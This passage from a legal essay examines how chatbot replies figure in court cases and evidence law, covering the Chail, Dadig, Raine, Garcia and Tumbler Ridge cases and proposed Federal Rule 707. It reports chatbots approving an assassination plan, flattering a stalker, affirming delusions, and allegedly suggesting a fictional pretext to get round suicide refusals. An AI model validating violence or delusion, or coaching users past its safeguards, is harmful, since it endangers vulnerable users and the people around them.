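Tests with simulated users avoid some of these problems, since every model receives the same messages. In *The Psychogenic Machine*, Au Yeung and colleagues (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted conversations of 12 turns, in which a user grew steadily more delusional and then asked for help with something harmful. On a scale from 0 (the model challenges the delusion) to 2 (it confirms it), the models averaged 0.91. They offered a safety intervention, such as a suggestion to seek help, in only about a third of the turns that called for one. Like human labellers, they did worse when the script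 hinted at the danger than when it stated it.

Those figures describe models of 2025, and providers have replaced most of them since. Someone examining an old case would need results for the version the defendant used. Even those results couldn't replace a transcript. If a defendant says that a deleted reply encouraged him to attack someone, a finding that chatbots did this in a third of comparable cases makes his account plausible, but only the lost reply could show whether the chatbot encouraged him.

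### Sarai and the Windsor Castle intruder

Courts were considering encouragement from chatbots before such research existed. On Christmas morning in 2021, police arrested Jaswant Singh Chail in the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow. He told officers he wanted to kill Queen Elizabeth II. Lee (2023) reported for the BBC, in *Man jailed in UK's first treason case for 40 years*, that an AI "girlfriend" called Sarai had encouraged his plans. Chail had created Sarai earlier that month with Replika, an AI companion app, and had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with the chatbot.

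Prosecutors put some of the messages before the court. When Chail announced that he was an assassin, Sarai replied that it was "impressed". When he wrote that he believed his purpose was to assassinate the Queen, it answered, "That's very wise". Both replies encouraged him, and the second approved of killing a named person, but neither escalated the plan, because Chail had already supplied the role, the act and the target. Before he started talking to Sarai, he had also tried to join the armed forces and the Ministry of Defence Police, which prosecutors described as attempts to get close to the royal family. The messages are therefore weak evidence that the software gave him the idea, but better evidence that it helped sustain the idea, because for three weeks it answered him at any hour with approval.

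Chail pleaded guilty, so the court did not need the replies to establish what he intended. They could bear only on his state of mind and how much blame he deserved. Mr Justice Hilliard sentenced him at the Central Criminal Court on October 5, 2023, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *R -v- Chail* (2023). ObiterJ (2023), a legal blog, lists the terms as 44 months for the treason offense, 16 months for having an offensive weapon and 48 months for threats to kill. The total was nine years in custody, followed by five on extended licence.

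The judge accepted that Chail had become psychotic, and used the Mental Health Act to send him to hospital until he was well enough to move to prison, if he recovered. But the judge also found that Chail had harbored homicidal thoughts, and acted on them, before the psychosis began. A warm reply from Sarai could help explain how a lonely man persisted with his plan, but Chail had chosen his aim earlier, when his mind was clearer.

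### The advice Brett Dadig described

In the prosecution of Brett Dadig, a self-styled influencer from a Pittsburgh suburb, ChatGPT's words reached the court mostly through the defendant. The U.S. Attorney's Office announcement *Whitehall Borough Resident Charged with Cyberstalking, Interstate Stalking and Threats* (2025) says a federal grand jury charged him in December 2025 with 14 counts of those offenses. The case involved 11 women, many of whom he had met at gyms. Court Watch's *ChatGPT told a violent stalker to embrace the haters, indictment says* reports that he called ChatGPT his "therapist" and "best friend" on his podcast.

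According to the indictment, ChatGPT encouraged Dadig to continue the podcast because it was creating "haters", which meant money. It told him his critics were "building a voice in you that can't be ignored". When he asked about his future wife, it suggested he might meet her at a gym and told him "your job is to keep broadcasting every story, every post". He also said ChatGPT had told him to keep messaging women and visit places where the "wife type" gathers.

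These replies are alarming when read with the rest of the indictment, because Dadig was following women from their workplaces and violating protection orders while, by his account, he was getting advice from ChatGPT to visit more gyms. On their own, the replies are ordinary flattery and dating advice. They encourage a podcast and a search for a wife, and none of the quoted text approves of following or threatening anyone. Whether the gym suggestion was neutral information or practical help depends on what Dadig had told ChatGPT. It was a serious failure if he had written that gyms were banning him for harassing women, but ordinary advice if he had written only that he was lonely and liked exercise.

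The published accounts don't reveal what Dadig had typed, and several of the replies come from his own descriptions. Ward's *Indictment says accused cyberstalker blames ChatGPT for condoning behavior* attributes the encouragement to Dadig's claims. The Star's *A US man was indicted for allegedly cyberstalking women* (2025) reports that he allegedly told authorities about the prediction that he would meet his wife at a "boutique gym". A man who wants to feel chosen by God may quote the flattering part of a reply and leave out any part that told him to respect people's boundaries. His version is therefore poor evidence of how ChatGPT behaved, though it is still useful evidence of the message he took from it, or wanted others to think he took.

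The order of events weakens the idea that ChatGPT sent him to the gyms. Court Watch reports that several Pittsburgh gyms banned him in the summer of 2024, and he later pleaded guilty to charges covering May to November 2025. Unless ChatGPT recommended gyms to him before the first bans, he was already harassing women at gyms when it did.

Prosecutors brought up the chatbot before Dadig had offered any defense, as TribLive pointed out soon after the indictment. His remarks helped them show that he knew people objected to his behavior and had come to see their objections as a reason to continue. On March 19, 2026, he pleaded guilty to 11 counts. The U.S. Attorney's Office's *Whitehall Borough Resident Pleads Guilty to 11 Counts of Cyberstalking* (2026) said that he had "relied on advice" from a chatbot while stalking his victims, a stronger claim than the quoted replies support.

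A judge sentenced him in October 2026 to nearly four years in prison and called his conduct "profound, outrageous, and inexcusable", according to WPXI's *Convicted cyberstalker sentenced to years in prison for harassing women online* (2026). The report does not mention ChatGPT.

### Why encouragement rarely excuses a user

Criminal liability generally depends on what the defendant did and with what state of mind, and a person who acts on someone else's urging still acts intentionally. If a friend had told Chail that his plan was wise, the friend might have been guilty too, but Chail would have been no less guilty. Replacing the friend with software removes a possible second defendant but does not change Chail's guilt. Praise does not amount to duress either, because duress normally requires a threat of death or serious injury.

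Under American federal law, encouragement from a private company's chatbot is not entrapment, however strong it was, because the defense requires that the government induced the crime. The defendant must also not have been already disposed to commit it. The defense could become available if police ran the chatbot themselves or arranged for a provider to steer a suspect. The exact replies would then be crucial, since they would show whether the chatbot offered an opportunity or pressured someone who had hesitated. English law has no entrapment defense as such, but a court can halt a prosecution if state agents lured the defendant into the offense.

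A model's replies can matter more when the defendant was mentally ill. The federal insanity defense requires a severe mental disease or defect that left the defendant unable to appreciate what he was doing or that it was wrong. A transcript in which a chatbot agreed with a delusion for months can help a psychiatrist show that the user believed it. A transcript can also hurt the defense if the user argued with the model's warnings, because he evidently understood that others thought the act was wrong.

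Some American states reduce murder to manslaughter when the killer honestly but unreasonably believed that he had to defend himself. California does not allow this when the belief was purely delusional. If a frightened man killed his neighbor after a chatbot told him that the neighbor's behavior matched that of a poisoner, his lawyer could argue that the belief came partly from the chatbot and so was not purely delusional. The lawyer would need the chatbot's reply to make this argument. It seems untested, and prosecutors would answer that the man already suspected his neighbor and put the question to the chatbot himself.

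Sentencing is the most natural stage at which to consider a model's encouragement. American federal judges can consider almost any information about a defendant's background, character and conduct, including a lonely man's dependence on software that praised him. The benefit to the defendant will usually be modest, because he also has to explain why he kept returning to the encouragement, and the same transcript may contain warnings he ignored.

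### Garcia and Raine: the reply as the alleged wrong

In a growing number of civil suits, the defendant is the company that made the chatbot, and the user is the victim or the attacker. The plaintiffs typically argue that the chatbot is a defective product, or that the company was negligent or failed to warn of its dangers. A civil jury needs only to find a claim more likely true than not, which is a lower standard than a prosecutor must meet. But the plaintiffs must also prove that the replies helped cause the harm, which a prosecutor often doesn't have to do. *VCT* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tamper-evident chat records, notes that the plaintiffs in two such suits, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and *Raine v. OpenAI*, treated the models' outputs as central facts.

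Megan Garcia sued in a Florida federal court in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. He had formed an intense attachment to a character on Character.AI, a service on which users talk to invented personalities. In their last exchange, he asked what would happen if he could "come home" right away, and the character answered, "please do, my sweet king". Read alone, the reply invites a boy to come home, but Garcia argued that earlier conversations had given the phrase another meaning. She also argued that the software should have broken character instead of continuing the romance. Someone who read only the final exchange could not be confident about what the reply meant.

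Character Technologies, which ran the service, expressed sorrow at the death, denied the allegations and argued that the First Amendment protected the character's words as speech. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the suit to go ahead and said she was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the output was speech. The company also said that its service let users edit a character's replies, and that the user had rewritten some of them to make them sexually explicit. If so, the model did not write some of the words that appeared under the character's name, and only a log that recorded the edits could distinguish them from the model's own. In January 2026, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, so no jury decided what the replies meant or whether they contributed to Sewell's death.

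Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco in August 2025, four months after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. Their complaint relies heavily on counts. It alleges that Adam mentioned suicide 213 times in his conversations with ChatGPT and that ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times, about six times as often. It also alleges that OpenAI's own software flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 percent confidence and 23 with more than 90 percent.

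These two sets of numbers are evidence of different things. A count of mentions shows how often a topic came up, not how the model handled it, because a reply that gives a suicide hotline number and a reply that romanticizes suicide both count as mentions. OpenAI said in its November 2025 answer that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Even if each of those passages used the word "suicide" three times, they would account for only about 300 of the 1,275 mentions. Someone would still have to label most of the rest to tell whether ChatGPT was comforting, informing or encouraging him.

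The flags are better evidence about OpenAI than the replies are. They do not appear in the replies, and Adam would not have seen them. If the complaint is right, the company's software repeatedly detected signs of danger while the conversations continued. That would support an argument that OpenAI could have intervened, although a software score does not show that any employee knew about Adam. More than half of the flagged messages scored no higher than 50 percent, and the 23 that scored above 90 percent are the hardest for the company to dismiss as false alarms.

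OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused the death. It blamed Adam's "misuse" of the product, said his suicidal thoughts had begun years before he used it, and accused the family of quoting selectively from the chats. It filed transcripts with the court under seal. The two sides also disagree about how he got past ChatGPT's refusals. OpenAI says he evaded its safeguards, while the family alleges that ChatGPT suggested it could discuss suicide if the purpose was fiction. The chat record should show who raised this pretext first. If Adam did, it is evidence of his persistence, but if ChatGPT did, the model showed him how to get past its own refusal.

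Many other families have since brought similar claims. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counts 33 coordinated suits against the company in San Francisco Superior Court. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (December 1, 2026) describes OpenAI's liability as undecided. One plaintiff, Charbel Habib, told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of his 15-year-old son Mathias's sessions with ChatGPT. Habib believes the conversations persuaded Mathias that a person of good character was bound to suffer. The count shows how much the subject dominated the sessions, but Habib's claim depends on whether ChatGPT introduced that conclusion or discussed one Mathias had already reached.

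People who need full logs cannot always get them. The estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in Connecticut in 2025, is among those in dispute with OpenAI over access.

### Tumbler Ridge and what the company knew

On February 10, 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself (Chiang, *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting*, The Canadian Press, 2026). Victims and their families filed seven lawsuits in April, and surviving staff and students filed 30 more in September. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* gives the total as 37 claims against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

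The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's software flagged Van Rootselaar's account about eight months before the attack for "gun violence activity and attack planning". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026), the plaintiffs also allege that a safety team reviewed the conversations and recommended a referral to police. Company leaders allegedly overruled the team in June 2025 and closed the account instead, after which she opened another.

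This claim hardly depends on ChatGPT's replies. Even if the model had refused every request and urged her to see a doctor, her own messages could have given OpenAI reason to call the police. Those refusals would, if anything, strengthen the argument that the company recognized the danger. The most important evidence is therefore the parts of the log users don't see, such as the flag and its date, and the company's internal messages about what to do.

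Jay Edelson, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, also made a broader accusation, telling reporters that "the chatbot is helping plan murders" and contrasting this with asking a search engine where to buy a gun. That allegation does depend on the replies, and The Straits Times' account of the complaints quotes none of them. The name of the flag doesn't show whether ChatGPT helped, because a user can plan an attack in messages that the model refuses to answer. ChatGPT's replies on the second account could matter even more, since a reply from the weeks before the attack would be closer to the deaths than anything from June 2025.

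Altman apologized to the town in a public letter for not reporting the account. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, rejected the suggestion that its staff do not prioritize safety. He also denied the plaintiffs' claim that Chris Lehane, head of global affairs, took part in the original decision about a referral. Moon (2026) reported in Engadget, in *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*, that the province's government brought its own suit in September over the failure to notify authorities. The seven earlier cases were still in progress when the survivors filed theirs, and the allegations remain unproved.

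### Florida's criminal investigation

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has asked whether a chatbot's replies could make its provider criminally liable. In April 2025, a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in Tallahassee. Prosecutors charged Phoenix Ikner, a student there, with murder and attempted murder, and he was still awaiting trial a year later. Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, after his office reviewed conversations between ChatGPT and an account linked to Ikner. He said that ChatGPT had given "significant advice" before the attack and that, "if ChatGPT were a person", it would face murder charges. OpenAI said the chatbot was "not responsible", according to Ars Technica's *Florida probes ChatGPT role in mass shooting* (2026).

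"Advice" could mean neutral information or practical help, depending on whether Ikner had already said he planned to shoot people. Judging fairly which it was would require the exact replies, everything he had typed before each one, and any notes the software carried over from other conversations.

Even the worst label would not be enough to make a criminal case. Florida treats a person who helps with a crime as guilty of it only if the person intended the crime to take place and said or did something to assist it. The logs could prove the assistance but not that anyone at OpenAI intended a shooting, and a model's output does not obviously express anyone's intention. In comparing the model to a person, Uthmeier assumes intent, which would be the hardest element to prove. Evidence that employees had read the conversations and let them continue would bring the case closer to the Tumbler Ridge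 allegations, but knowing of a danger is not the same as intending the result.

OpenAI has made a related argument in a civil suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarizes the company's motion asking a federal court in Florida to dismiss a woman's claim that ChatGPT encouraged the attack. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. The transcript is direct evidence of what it could have known. OpenAI's position is strong if Ikner never declared a plan. If he did, the company would have to argue that it did not know what its software received, which is harder when it also runs software to look for such messages.

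Florida sued OpenAI on June 1, 2026, but the criminal investigation does not appear to have produced a charge against the company. In September, Uthmeier called for new laws with criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes, according to WFSU News' *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes* (2026). Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes* reports that the proposal also includes heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitoring. A prosecutor confident that existing law covered the Florida State University replies would have less need for such a statute, though he might still want one for future cases.

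On September 28, Uthmeier asked the judge in the civil case for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from developing new models until it adds safety measures (Kveglis, 2026, *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development*, Fox 13 Tampa).

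## Whether a chatbot's reply counts as a statement in the law of evidence

Suppose a man is on trial in an American federal court for poisoning his wife. Two days before she died, he asked a chatbot, "Would twenty of my tablets be too many for her?" The chatbot answered, "That dose is lethal." Prosecutors want the jury to see both lines, and the judge has to decide whether the Federal Rules of Evidence allow it. The man's question is easy to deal with, but the chatbot's answer is harder because the rules define a statement as something a person makes.

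### The exchange under the federal rules

Under Rule 401, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. The man's question suggests he was thinking about how much of his medicine his wife could take, and the chatbot's reply makes it more likely that he knew the danger.

The chatbot's answer helps show the man's state of mind only if he read it. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that proposes changes to the federal evidence rules, uses nearly the same example to explain Rule 104(b) in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). When a party offers a statement to prove someone's state of mind, its relevance depends on that person having heard it. The judge doesn't have to be convinced that the man read the answer, only that a reasonable jury could find it more likely than not. A four-word answer on an open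 screen would normally be enough, but a warning in the twelfth paragraph of a long reply might not be.

Rule 403 allows a judge to exclude relevant evidence when the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value as proof. Evidence is not unfair merely because it hurts the defendant. Jurors here might treat the chatbot as an authority on poisons, but a judge can usually address that risk with an instruction. Instructions may work less well for pictures. In the Palisades Fire case, Judge Hwang excluded ChatGPT's images of a burning city but let prosecutors show the prompts.

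The hearsay rule excludes out-of-court statements offered to prove what they assert. It does not block the man's question, because Rule 801(d)(2) exempts a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them, and a question may not assert anything anyway. If the man had typed, "I'm worried that she takes too many," his own lawyer could not use that exemption to offer the message and would need another route, such as the exception in Rule 803(3) for statements about a person's state of mind at the time.

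The chatbot's answer is not the defendant's own statement, so prosecutors need a different argument for admitting it. They can say that no person made it, that they are offering it for a purpose other than its truth, or that the defendant adopted it.

### The argument that no person made the reply

Rule 801 defines a statement as a person's assertion and a declarant as the person who made it. An article on Pace University's advocacy blog explains that this is why breathalyzer readings, GPS data and security-system logs fall outside the hearsay rule.

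Courts have extended the same reasoning to some AI systems. In *Malia v. State Farm*, decided in July 2025, an insurance company relied on a wind report from a system that combined storm models, radar data and AI. A federal court in Tennessee rejected the policyholder's objection that the report was hearsay, citing a consensus among appeals courts that "machine-generated data cannot be hearsay", according to Internet Cases' *Can generative AI turn hearsay into admissible evidence?*. Daily Journal's *AI-generated evidence in California courts* notes that under California's evidence code, too, an AI system's output can fall outside the hearsay rule, and does so more readily the less a human contributes to it.

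In *Warner v. Gilbarco* (2026), a federal court in Michigan also described ChatGPT and similar programs as "tools, not persons", according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rejects Privilege Claims for AI-Generated Chat Materials*. But the case concerned the confidentiality of a litigant's preparations, not hearsay.

The precedents behind *Malia* dealt with records such as fax transmission logs and a report from a Taser, which are very different from generated prose. A breath-test machine measures one physical quantity, and a technician can check it against a sample of known strength. The chatbot in the poisoning case composed a sentence from patterns in text that people had written, rather than measuring anything, and it might have composed a different one in response to the same question. Much of the content of its replies began as human assertions that nobody can now trace or test.

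Sometimes the human source is the user. Internet Cases argues that if a person supplies the factual claims, a court is likely to treat the output as a rewording of them. Suppose the man had told the chatbot that his wife once threatened him with a knife, then asked for a summary of his marriage. The summary would repeat his claim, but his lawyer shouldn't be able to present it as independent proof of the threat just because software wrote it.

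Taken literally, the argument would also make far too much evidence admissible. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor at Vanderbilt, points out that no rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator. In a forthcoming article, whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to cover statements by AI. The Advisory Committee disagrees. According to Furman's report, the hearsay rule is a poor fit because its remedy is cross-examination, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process.

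The committee is right that a stricter hearsay rule could not make a chatbot testify, but the rule also limits what evidence can be used to prove. Under Bellin's proposal, the officer could not repeat ChatGPT's conclusion as proof of guilt unless an exception applied. Prosecutors could still use "That dose is lethal" to show what the man had been told.

Bellin's harder problem is finding hearsay exceptions that suit software. The exceptions for excited utterances and dying declarations require a speaker with a mind, as the Pace University article observes, and a chatbot is never startled and never expects to die. The exception for business records would require testimony that the output came from a regular and trustworthy process. Rule 807, a residual exception for statements with sufficient guarantees of trustworthiness, is probably the best fit, but a judge applying it would have to assess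 the AI's reliability directly.

One recent ruling against an AI-assisted translation of a text message is weak authority on whether a reply that software wrote alone is hearsay, because a human with a personal stake produced the translation. The headline of Mealey's *Magistrate Judge* (2026) reports that a man's use of AI made the translated message hearsay. According to the summary beneath it, however, the court rejected the exhibit because it could not be authenticated, since the translator had relied on AI and had also sent the original message.

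Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, anticipated much of this trouble in *Machine Testimony*. She found that courts variously treated machine output as hearsay, as physical evidence or as a method behind an expert's opinion, and called the results "intellectually incoherent". As the rules are now worded, the argument that no person made the reply will probably succeed in most American courts. But it shows only that the reply is not hearsay, and gives a jury no reason to believe the reply's claim that twenty tablets would kill.

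### What the prosecutor wants the reply to prove

Prosecutors in the poisoning case can avoid the question of whether software makes statements if they use the chatbot's reply only to show that the man had been warned. Even if a pharmacist had told him "That dose is lethal," the words would not be hearsay when used for that purpose. They would be hearsay only if prosecutors used them to prove that the dose could kill.

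| Reply | What a party wants to prove with it | Does it matter whether the reply is true? |
|---|---|---|
| "That dose is lethal." | The user had a warning | No |
| "That dose is lethal." | The dose could kill | Yes |
| "That dose is safe." | The user thought it was safe | No |
| "Last week you told me you wanted her gone." | The user had said so a week earlier | Yes |

The example about the safe dose shows the distinction most clearly, because the defense would offer that reply knowing it was false. The example about last week is easier to misjudge, because a reply that draws on saved notes can look like a record of what the user typed. If prosecutors want to prove what the user said, they should find the original message, since the chatbot may have paraphrased his words or made them up.

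A court can also admit a reply to explain what the user's next message meant. American courts have long admitted an informant's half of a recorded conversation on this basis, because the defendant's half may be unintelligible alone. Hisham Abugharbieh allegedly typed "How would they find out" to ChatGPT, a message that may be unintelligible without the reply before it. If one side leaves out such context, the other side's right to insist on it depends mainly on Rule 106, the rule of completeness.

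Families who sue a provider rely on similar reasoning. The Raines allege that sending ChatGPT's replies to their son was itself the wrong, so when they offer those replies as evidence, they are not asking a jury to accept them as true.

In all these uses, parties can easily abuse the labels "context" and "effect on the reader". The Supreme Court considered a similar tactic in *Smith v. Arizona* (2024), where an expert repeated an absent analyst's findings, supposedly just to explain the basis of an opinion. The findings supported the opinion only if they were true, so the Court treated them as offered to prove that they were true. A judge can test a chatbot's reply in the same way, by asking whether it would still help the party offering it if it were false.

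The reply "That dose is lethal" passes this test as evidence of knowledge. Even if twenty tablets would only have caused a long sleep, the reply would still suggest that the man expected them to kill. Prosecutors would then call a toxicologist to prove what the tablets could do. If they called none and told the jury that "even the chatbot knew it would kill her", they would be using the reply for its truth, and the defense could object.

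A judge can tell jurors to consider the reply only as evidence of what the man knew. They may find this hard, but the risk is small when a qualified witness has already testified that the dose was lethal. The risk is much greater when the reply concerns a disputed point that no other evidence establishes.

In *Ross v. United States* (2025), the District of Columbia's highest court considered whether there was enough evidence to convict a woman of animal cruelty for leaving her dog in a parked car on a hot day. It overturned her conviction by two votes to one, and Greenberg Traurig's *DC Court of Appeals Weighs in on Use of Large Language Models* reports that both the majority and the dissent used ChatGPT to support their arguments. Because the judges obtained ChatGPT's answers long afterward, those answers can't show what the owner knew at the time and are useful only if they are correct.

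### When the user adopts the reply

Under Rule 801(d)(2)(B), someone else's statement counts as a party's own if it is one the party "manifested that it adopted or believed to be true". If the man had answered the chatbot, "Right, so twenty is enough," prosecutors could argue that he had accepted its claim. If the court agreed, the jury could treat the reply as true, which it could not do if the reply were admitted only for context. His agreement would still be poor proof of what the tablets do, since he may know nothing about pharmacology, but it would be good evidence of what he believed.

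Users can adopt a chatbot's reply more or less clearly. Someone who copies a reply into an email and writes "this is exactly my view" has plainly adopted it. Brett Dadig, the Pittsburgh stalker who repeated ChatGPT's praise on his podcast, came close, although reporting what a chatbot said is not quite the same as endorsing it. When ChatGPT declined to draw widespread suffering, Jonathan Rinderknecht replied, "That's the reality." He was arguing with the refusal, so prosecutors could use the refusal as context for his answer but could hardly call it his own view.

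A user who carries out a chatbot's plan shows more commitment to it than one who types "thanks". On March 16, 2026, the Delaware Court of Chancery found that a gaming company's chief executive had followed ChatGPT's guidance in breaching a $500 million acquisition agreement, according to Alston & Bird (2026). The poisoning case is less clear, because someone who gives another person twenty tablets after reading that they are lethal may have believed the warning or disbelieved it.

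Silence is the weakest basis for finding that a user adopted a chatbot's reply. American courts sometimes infer agreement when a person hears an accusation, understands it and doesn't deny it, on the theory that an innocent person would normally protest. That theory depends on social pressure, such as the risk of losing a friend's trust by not answering when the friend says "you're planning to kill her". A chatbot user doesn't face that risk and may just close the app. Chatbot replies also often contain many claims, and few users correct each one they reject.

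A prosecutor could respond that some people do argue with chatbots, as Rinderknecht did, so a talkative user's failure to dispute a serious accusation suggests that he accepted it. That might be persuasive if the log showed that the user had corrected the chatbot's errors about trivial matters minutes earlier. Without a pattern like this, a judge should be slow to find that a user adopted a reply by ignoring it.

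### A speaker that nobody can cross-examine

The Sixth Amendment gives a criminal defendant the right "to be confronted with the witnesses against him". Under *Crawford v. Washington* (2004), prosecutors generally can't use an absent person's "testimonial" statement to prove what it asserts unless the person is unavailable and the defendant had an earlier chance to cross-examine them. Courts usually treat a statement as testimonial if its primary purpose was to establish past events for a later prosecution.

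A chatbot's reply to a private user will rarely be testimonial. The software answered the poisoner because he asked it a question, not to help police build a case. Prosecutors who offer the answer only to show what he knew are also not using it to prove that what it says is true. The Confrontation Clause gives him little protection on either ground.

The Confrontation Clause matters more when the state asks the question. Suppose detectives had pasted the wife's blood results into a chatbot and asked whether her husband's account was possible, and it answered that he was lying. The answer would serve the same purpose as a forensic analyst's report, but there would be no analyst for the defense to cross-examine. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause covers automated statements. Justice Sotomayor's concurrence in *Bullcoming v. New Mexico* (2011) left open whether prosecutors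 could introduce "raw data generated by a machine" alongside an expert's testimony, but a chatbot's opinion that someone is lying is hardly raw data.

*Human Confrontation* (Coleman, 2026) argues that some automated statements should count as testimonial, particularly when police replace human analysts with machines. Prosecutors would then have to produce a "proximate witness", a person connected closely enough with the system to answer for it. Courts would choose this witness by considering a person's involvement, knowledge, representativeness and responsibility. Coleman does not think handing over the code would be enough, because a defendant also has an interest in facing a human accuser.

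The proposal works better for flags that an employee has reviewed than for ordinary chatbot replies. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged the Tumbler Ridge attacker's account for "attack planning". If prosecutors in a different case wanted to use such a flag to prove that a defendant was planning an attack, they might call the employee who reviewed the conversation to explain why they agreed with the software. An ordinary reply normally has no human reviewer. An engineer could explain how the model generates text, but not why it produced "lethal" rather than "dangerous" in a particular reply. The engineer's testimony might still satisfy the Constitution, because the Supreme Court has held that defendants are entitled to an opportunity for effective cross-examination, not to every answer they might want.

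The law could also change. Coleman notes that Justice Gorsuch criticized the primary-purpose test in 2025 and would instead ask whether the government is using a statement at trial in place of live testimony. Under that approach, the fact that a chatbot first produced its reply for a private user would matter less. A prosecutor who relied on "That dose is lethal" instead of calling a toxicologist would have a weaker argument for admitting the reply, if a court was willing to call a chatbot a witness at all.

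### Proposed Federal Rule 707

The Advisory Committee has tried to deal with AI evidence through rules on reliability instead of hearsay. Under Rule 702, an expert witness may give an opinion only if it will help the jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, and comes from reliable methods that the expert has applied reliably. Proposed Rule 707 would prevent a party from avoiding those requirements by presenting an AI system's conclusion without an expert.

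According to Law360, the original proposal covered "machine-generated evidence" that a party offered "without an expert witness" and that "would be subject to Rule 702 if testified to by a witness". A court could admit such evidence only if it met the requirements of Rule 702(a) to (d). The exemption for "basic scientific instruments" in an early draft became one for "simple scientific instruments" in the version the committee published, wording that the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) criticized.

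Public comment on the proposed rule on AI evidence ran from August 15, 2025, to February 16, 2026. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, which gives those dates, reports that the Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative needs. Washington Legal Foundation, a business-oriented legal group, argued that the rule would encourage parties to offer unreliable AI evidence. But Furman's report notes that Rule 702 does not clearly apply to AI output that a party offers without an expert. If so, parties can already offer AI output this way, and the new rule would make it harder.

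According to Furman's report, a few commentators saw no problem to address yet, but many others, including the ACLU and the New York City Bar Association, said that parties were already presenting AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The report's example of such evidence is facial recognition, which does not generate prose.

In May 2026 the committee redrafted the rule without sending it forward. The new text replaces "machine-generated evidence" with "a product of artificial intelligence" and sets out the four requirements of Rule 702 in full. It would also:

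- ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence, while allowing other proof in exceptional circumstances;
- require reasonable notice to the other side;
- exclude facts so well established that a judge can accept them without proof.

The draft defines artificial intelligence as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward objectives that humans set. This definition would almost certainly cover a chatbot. The accompanying note advises judges to consider what records a system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. Most chatbot replies would be hard to reproduce.

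Neither version is in force. The Standing Committee, which supervises the Advisory Committee, took no action in June and left the draft for further study. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. The Advisory Committee planned an October symposium on whether it needed the rule, according to Lawyers for Civil Justice's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. By the autumn, officials were moving slowly toward shelving the project, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*. Bellin's statement that the proposal "did not survive" public comment is true of the original text, but the committee had kept a revised draft for study.

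Even if it took effect, Rule 707 would not apply to a reply that a party offered only as context. It would cover AI output that would require an expert if it came from a human witness. A friend who testified, "The pharmacist told him that dose was lethal," to show that the man had been warned would be reporting what was said, not giving an expert opinion, and the same would be true of a chatbot's reply offered for that purpose. If prosecutors used the reply to prove that twenty tablets can kill, they would be offering a toxicological opinion, and the rule would apply.

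Whether Rule 707 applies to a record can depend on what the record is used to prove. OpenAI's software allegedly scored some of Adam Raine's messages above 90 percent for self-harm. His parents could use those scores to show that the company had notice of danger without triggering Rule 707, but a party who used them to prove that Adam was suicidal would probably have to show that the scoring was reliable.

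It is less clear how the draft applies to a reply that the user adopted. Courts generally don't require a party's own statements to meet the standards for expert testimony, so prosecutors might argue that an adopted reply was the user's statement and no longer a product of AI. The draft does not address that argument. Accepting the argument would let a user's careless "ok" replace a reliability test, and a judge could reasonably reject it because the user's agreement does not make the chatbot more accurate.

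### England and Wales

The definition in the Criminal Justice Act 2003 is much like the American one. For the purposes of the hearsay rules, a statement is "any representation of fact or opinion made by a person by whatever means". A chatbot's reply falls outside this definition, at least when it does more than repeat the user's own words.

But section 129 adds a safeguard that the federal rules lack. If the accuracy of a machine's representation of a fact depends on information that a person supplied, directly or indirectly, a party can't use it as evidence of that fact without proving that the information was accurate. Parliament had simpler devices in mind, and preserved the presumption that a mechanical device was properly set. For a chatbot, that information arguably includes both the user's prompt and the enormous amount of writing the model learned from. Nobody could prove all of that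 accurate, so an English prosecutor would have serious difficulty using "That dose is lethal" as evidence that the dose was lethal.

Using the reply to show what the man had been told would be much easier. In *Subramaniam v Public Prosecutor* (1956), a Malayan appeal, the Privy Council held that a man accused of carrying ammunition could testify about threats from insurgents, because the threats could explain why he acted as he did whether or not they were true. English courts have followed that reasoning ever since, and it applies equally to words on a screen. English judges have traditionally treated silence as acceptance of an accusation only when the people involved were speaking on even terms, and a user and an app do not seem to be.

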